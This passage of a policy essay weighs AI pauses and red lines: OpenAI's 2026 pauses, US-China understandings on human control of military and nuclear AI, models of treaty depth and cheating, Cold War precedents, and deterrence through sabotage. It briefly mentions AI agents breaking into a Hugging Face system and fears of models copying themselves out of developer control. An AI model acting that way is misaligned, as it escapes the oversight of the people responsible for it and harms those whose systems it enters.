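Events in 2026 give some evidence on whether developers can stop. Employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Dario Amodei followed with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

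That promise is useful, but it is not a slowdown. Evaluators can report that a model is dangerous, but they can't stop anyone from training the next one. The coordination would do more, but it is much harder for companies to arrange by themselves, partly because agreements between competitors to limit what they produce can raise antitrust concerns.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September went further than any promise, because the company actually stopped work. The August pause disproves the strongest version of the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, but it shows little more than that. The pause in reinforcement learning was partial and lasted two weeks, and OpenAI decided when to end it. Scher and colleagues had estimated that the whole United States could pause for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Two weeks is well within that, although OpenAI's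 closest American rivals are much closer to it than any Chinese company is.

Sanders' office was harsher, saying that none of the companies that had talked of pausing had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. That is unfair to OpenAI, which did hold back its largest planned training run. But the pauses followed frightening incidents and stopped dangerous work until protections were in place. A ban on superintelligence would require companies to stop for years when nothing has gone wrong, which nobody has tried.

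### Whether people have to choose

Many supporters back both approaches. PauseAI signed the Global Call and displays the Statement on Superintelligence on its front page. Hinton, Bengio, Mary Robinson and Yuval Noah Harari have signed both. The Global Call's organisers have also moved closer to a ban. Their 2026 statement asks governments to limit AI that improves itself, which many people regard as the most likely route to superintelligence.

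MIRI's team also plans to start with transparency and measures to build trust between governments, and to reach the full treaty only as support grows. They point out that the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because those were hard to detect. The precedent is mixed, since underground tests continued long afterward, and a reader who worries that a partial ban implies permission for whatever it leaves out could cite it against them.

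The two approaches overlap most in inspection. A register of large chip clusters would help enforce a red line on dangerous training runs, and the draft treaty could not work without one, so both campaigns could ask for it together without agreeing on what superintelligence is. They may still disagree about how long the early stages can take. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after the second to keep catching the same models.

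## Are a few minimal lines all that rival powers can agree on?

The Global Call's organisers expect governments to accept a short list of prohibitions more readily than a ban on superintelligence. Their FAQ calls red lines the "lowest common denominator" for states, because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. On a strong reading, the United States and China can agree on only a few prohibitions, and campaigners who ask for more will lose even those.

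Specialists in both countries hold a similar view. One Chinese scholar, quoted in *AI Safety in China*, calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two powers "unrealistic" and recommends cooperating in narrow areas where both clearly face the same risk. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, conclude from earlier contacts that the two governments can sustain a dialogue if they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and both see some value in it.

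### What a rival will accept

Governments accept rules they expect to benefit from. When the other party is a rival, a government must also consider how much it would suffer if the rival secretly broke the rule. Few AI rules are both beneficial and low-risk in this sense, which is the argument for keeping the list of red lines short.

The table uses invented numbers for two rival countries, A and B. A positive number is a gain compared with having no rule.

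| Proposal | Gain to A | Gain to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control nuclear launch | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| Exchange of methods for testing AI models | +1 | +1 | Both accept |
| Inspected limit on computing power | +4 | −2 | B refuses |
| The same limit, plus a concession worth 3 from A to B | +1 | +1 | Both accept |

B refuses the limit on computing power even though the two countries together would gain as much from it as from exchanging test methods. If A gives up something worth 3 on another subject, such as a tariff, each country ends up 1 ahead. Any concession worth more than 2 and less than 4 would leave both better off. A and B are therefore restricted to minimal lines only if they have nothing to trade.

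Which country would be in the position of the United States would depend on how negotiators designed the limit. Freezing each country's stock of chips would favour the country with more of them, while a common ceiling would require that country to give up more.

Fear of cheating narrows the choice further. Suppose a rule is worth *G* to a country if its rival keeps it, and the country loses *L* if its rival secretly breaks it. If the chance of cheating is *c*, the country should accept only when (1 − *c*)*G* is greater than *cL*, which means

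*c* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

A country that keeps people in charge of its own nuclear weapons loses little by doing so even if its rival does not, so *L* is close to zero and it can sign almost regardless of *c*. The computing limit is much riskier. If it is worth only 1 unit to each country after the concession, and a rival's hidden training run would do 9 units of damage, a country should refuse the deal when it thinks the chance of cheating is 10% or more. A larger agreement therefore needs good inspection as well as something to trade.

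### Trading one issue for another

Rivals have made such trades under worse conditions. In October 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Rival powers have also agreed on far more than a few minimal rules. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors watch. The Soviet government accepted the larger cuts partly because the American missiles in Europe could reach its territory within minutes. The treaty is a counterexample to the claim that rivals can never agree on more than minimal rules. But it came 25 years after the Cuban missile crisis, when a new Soviet leader wanted to cut military spending, so it is a poor guide to how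 quickly rivals can reach such agreements.

The United States and China have plenty to bargain with. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) reports that several trade measures, including Chinese export controls on rare earths, are suspended until 10 January 2027. It also cites a South China Morning Post report that Trump and Xi will discuss trade, AI regulation and Taiwan when they meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The United States controls exports of the chips that Chinese developers want.

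So far the two governments have discussed these subjects at the same summits without visibly trading concessions on one for concessions on another. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on renting advanced chips remotely, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. The leaders' talks on AI went ahead anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that their understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

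Linking AI rules to other issues makes larger agreements possible but probably also makes them easier to break. A country that accepted an AI rule in exchange for a tariff cut may drop the rule if the tariff returns. China has already halted safety talks over an unrelated dispute. Under a 1998 agreement, the US and Chinese militaries meet to discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. China suspended the meetings in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

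### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

| When | Understanding on AI | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts of the meeting | AI in the rest of the nuclear system |
| September 2026, Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | White House fact sheet | What counts as an incident |
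| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans take part in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | What "major" and "involved" mean |
| 20 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks to reporters | Content and date |

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of these exchanges "modest". The Americans called the Geneva meeting "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

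In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only one of the Global Call's ten example lines that both presidents have endorsed in published accounts, and they did so ten months before the campaign began. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks on AI. Trump and Xi agreed to restart them in May 2026.

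In September, during Xi's state visit, the White House announced the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what the governments would have to tell each other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Kratsios stressed that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

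China says publicly that it wants more than a few minimal lines. In October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that China and the United States discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But China gives up nothing by asking for global rules while the United States refuses them, so the request is weak evidence of what China would sign.

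American policy also shifted, at least in what Trump said. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", because the technology might be "too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them. Because Trump's position changed this much in two months, it is hard to say what minimum both governments would accept.

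Russia is missing from all of these understandings, though it and the United States have by far the largest nuclear arsenals. Putin met Trump and Xi in November, and the three issued a joint statement. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (3 December 2026) lists its subjects as UN reform, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts. AI is not on the list. The article also reports slow progress on a Chinese-American memorandum about preventing military accidents, which Beijing had revealed after the September visit.

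### The word "major"

Only Bessent has described the Shenzhen understanding in any detail, and his descriptions differ. In one interview on 20 November he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the others might cover only something like an invasion.

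VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese account is more cautious than Bessent's. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says that China's foreign ministry mentioned preventing safety risks and keeping AI under human control, but did not mention specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike.

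The outcome of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons that week suggests that the narrower reading is right. The talks ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding limits, which the United States had opposed. The American government would have had less reason to resist such limits if it thought it had just promised to keep a person in every military decision. The "major" version is easier to reconcile with the American position, because a person can order an operation and leave a swarm of drones to choose the targets.

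Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A rule that a human must be "involved" would permit such reliance. On 28 November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had yet explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

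The nuclear line is clearer but has a similar gap. A president can decide alone to launch but rely on warnings that an AI system has sorted and interpreted. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, partly because AI may have benefits there. It thinks the two countries need "mutually acceptable red lines" for its use in these systems. They would have to decide, for example, whether software may judge that a radar signal is a missile.

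New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to reach a consensus that year. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute Perry World House, argues that governments may still find more room for agreement on AI in nuclear systems than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons.

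### Agreements that change nothing

The most damaging criticism of minimal agreements comes from the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had noticed that governments keep most of their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and his co-authors replied that governments mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that states comply with shallow agreements because they aren't tempted to cheat, and that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

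A small model makes the relationship exact. Let two countries each choose a level of restraint *x* between 0 and 1. A country gains *x* from its own restraint, because its AI is safer, and the same amount from its rival's, but its own restraint costs it *x*² in lost advantage. Without an agreement it chooses 0.5, where *x* − *x*² is largest. Both countries would do best if both chose 1, since each would then get 2*x* − *x*² = 1. If an agreement requires some *x* above 0.5, a country gains by quietly going back to 0.5, and the size of that gain is

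(*x* − 0.5)².

The expected penalty for cheating has to be at least this large.

| Restraint the agreement requires | Value to each country | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

An agreement to choose 0.5 gets perfect compliance without enforcement but achieves nothing. Modest agreements still do better in the model than the objection suggests. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 gains more than a third of the possible improvement and needs only a twenty-fifth of the penalty that full restraint would. This assumes that restraint requires little sacrifice at first and more later, which seems plausible for AI, since a state gives up much less by reporting an accident than by stopping a large training run.

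A practical way to judge an agreement's depth is to ask what a government has stopped doing, paid for or disclosed because of it. The Lima statement does badly on this test. The United States had already announced in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human in the loop for decisions on using nuclear weapons. China had been less explicit, so its public endorsement was new, but there is no sign that the endorsement changed any plans. The Shenzhen understanding, read narrowly, rules out something that generals do not seem to want.

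An agreement's depth can change over time, though. According to Liao, the Chinese army has looked to AI as a way to decide faster than its adversaries. If both armies come to believe that speed wins wars, a rule that restrained nobody in 2024 will start to restrain them. In the model, if the pressure to race grows until a country left alone would choose only 0.3, an agreement at 0.5 needs a penalty of 0.04, where it used to need none. The defenders of early minimal lines are right that such a line may matter later, but a line with no enforcement is weakest at that point, so governments would have to add inspection or penalties before the pressure arrives.

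### The hotline and the test ban

Supporters of minimal agreements reply that small steps create the channels and trust that larger ones need, and their favourite example is 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken nearly twelve hours to reach American leaders. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, and on 5 August they and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests.

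The order of events doesn't support the idea that the hotline led to the test ban. The hotline went into service on 30 August, after the governments had signed the treaty. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958 but couldn't agree on a complete one, partly because the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would allow only three. Once they left out underground tests, they no longer needed inspectors and quickly agreed on a treaty. Both agreements were more likely responses to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than steps in a plan.

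Still, the test ban demanded more than the Lima statement, because both superpowers had been testing heavily in the atmosphere and had to stop. More treaties followed, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. But the 1972 limits relied on spy satellites that let each side count the other's launchers, so better verification explains them at least as well as trust does. The small steps also did not prevent an arms race, and the world's stock of warheads more than doubled between 1963 and 1986. This history suggests that governments that want a deeper AI agreement later should fund ways to verify one now.

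The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it on the first morning of the war between Israel and its neighbours. A few days later Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the hotline to explain why American aircraft were heading towards it, so that Moscow would not misread the movement. Neither side had to trust the other or give up any weapons to use the hotline.

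A channel like this could be valuable for AI. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told ThePrint that both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. Samm Sacks of New America, another think tank, expected little from the talks but thought a channel for sharing observations would be an important start.

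Communication channels between America and China have a less encouraging record than those between America and the Soviet Union. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two ministries already had a telephone link. Beijing's suspension of the maritime talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan suggests that it sees contact partly as a favour it can withdraw.

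An AI channel also has a problem that the 1963 hotline did not. Kosygin knew what his own forces were doing, but a government may not know that a company's agents have broken into a system abroad. OpenAI's leaders failed to grasp their own warning signs for weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, so they could hardly have warned Washington, let alone Beijing. The channel will work much better if each government first requires its own developers to report such incidents quickly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues more broadly that unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, the leaders' endorsement will produce only "a channel rather than a process".

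### Shared interests that have produced no line

If shared danger were enough to produce agreement, the two countries should have agreed on more red lines by now. Neither gains from an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's control or from a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen. In the table's terms, a ban on either would be worth about +2 to each country. Yet no bilateral statement covers them, apart from general phrases such as Xi's wish that AI always remain under human control. The Center for American Progress (2026) urged officials from both countries to talk seriously about losing control of frontier models, arguing that recent incidents with rogue AI made the timing critical. It also saw signs of a possible opening for such talks.

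One explanation is that governments could accept such a ban more easily than they could write it. Both governments already control the decision that the nuclear line covers, but private companies build the systems that a line on self-replication would cover. Somebody would have to measure the ability to self-replicate and license the developers, and Washington would then have to accept at home some of the regulation that it opposes. So the list of possible agreements may be even shorter than the lowest common denominator implies, at least until one of the governments has the domestic law to carry out its side.

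### Agreements without the two leading powers

Governments that want more than a few minimal lines can also agree among themselves. In September 2026, 22 leaders issued a political declaration calling for frontier models to be tested before deployment, which is more than the United States and China have asked of each other. The leaders could go further partly because those two states, which have the most to lose, did not take part.

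Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave this approach some theoretical support in a later article, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). In their model, an agreement may end up deeper if it begins with the states that want the most cooperation and admits others over time. When all states join at the start, the least willing ones limit how much cooperation the agreement requires.

The model has a gap when applied to AI, because the least willing states are also home to the developers that the rules are about. An agreement without those states can be deep on paper and still cover hardly any frontier training. Middle powers can get round this only by acting on their own territory, for example by refusing to let untested models into their markets or public services. Their declaration does not commit them to that or to anything else, so it is as shallow as the Shenzhen understanding when judged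 by what each government has stopped, paid for or disclosed.

The declaration may be more useful as a source of pressure. If the testing it describes became the normal condition for selling in Europe, Canada and Australia, American companies would have to do it anyway, and Washington would give up less by promising to require it. Some of the negative numbers in the invented table would then become positive.

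### Deterrence through sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) doubt that rivals need to agree on much. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, in the older sense of the word. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The three say the great powers are already in roughly this situation, and they combine deterrence with limits on terrorists' access to AI and investment in domestic chip-making.

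This plan is attractive because it needs no signed agreement or inspectors. It also includes a penalty, which the US-China understandings lack. Data centres are large, hard to hide and easy to damage, so the threat is believable for projects that need many of them.

But the plan is only partly an alternative to red lines, because sabotage enforces a line that nobody has agreed on. Suppose a state would lose 50 units if its rival won the race, and expects 5 units of harm from retaliation if it attacks. If sabotage would certainly work, the state should attack once it thinks the rival's project has more than a 10% chance of winning. If the rival puts that chance at 2% and the state puts it at 15%, the rival will carry on in good conscience and then suffer what looks like an unprovoked attack. Nuclear deterrence mostly avoids this problem, since everyone can tell when a bomb has gone off.

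Mistakes about who was responsible would make this worse. After the Hugging Face break-in, a government that found hostile software in a data centre would have to ask whether a rival state or a stray AI agent had put it there. Under a policy of sabotage, it would suspect the rival first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise some of these dangers and recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities and become more open about their projects. Those measures require communication, and some would need agreement, so deterrence would probably work better with an incident channel.

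A state worried about falling behind may also fear sabotage less than losing the race. A negotiated limit could give that state a share of AI's benefits in return for stopping, which MAIM does not. Deterrence is therefore more plausible as a backstop for an agreement than as a replacement for one.

### Technical cooperation without bans

Governments could set prohibitions aside and cooperate on engineering. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. The scholar quoted in AI Safety in China suggested that the two sides hold technical exchanges on safety evaluation, run joint or parallel exercises, and discuss terms so that each knows what the other means by a risk.

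Sharing safety measures has worked before between enemies. In the early 1960s the United States developed locks that stop anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon, and officials described the idea openly so that the Soviet Union might copy it. Each country was safer if the other's weapons could not go off without permission. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares that case with later attempts to share nuclear safety technology. It finds that simple ideas are easy to share, but sharing complicated equipment takes more trust because experts must reveal much more about their own systems.

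Some AI safety methods are safer to share with rivals than others. A procedure for stopping a runaway agent is simple to describe, and its owner loses nothing if a rival adopts it. A good test of hacking ability is more sensitive because it contains examples of attacks that work, and a developer could train a model on them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* and judged research on verification and on shared protocols to be among the more suitable areas for cooperation. Verification research would also help a later agreement more than most things would, since fear of cheating makes a computing limit so hard to accept.

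Technical cooperation does not stop anyone from building anything, so governments that reject red lines can accept it, but campaigners find it unsatisfying. Still, it can require more of governments than a minimal prohibition does. If American and Chinese testers exchanged their methods, each government would be disclosing information it had kept to itself, which neither the Lima statement nor the Shenzhen understanding required.
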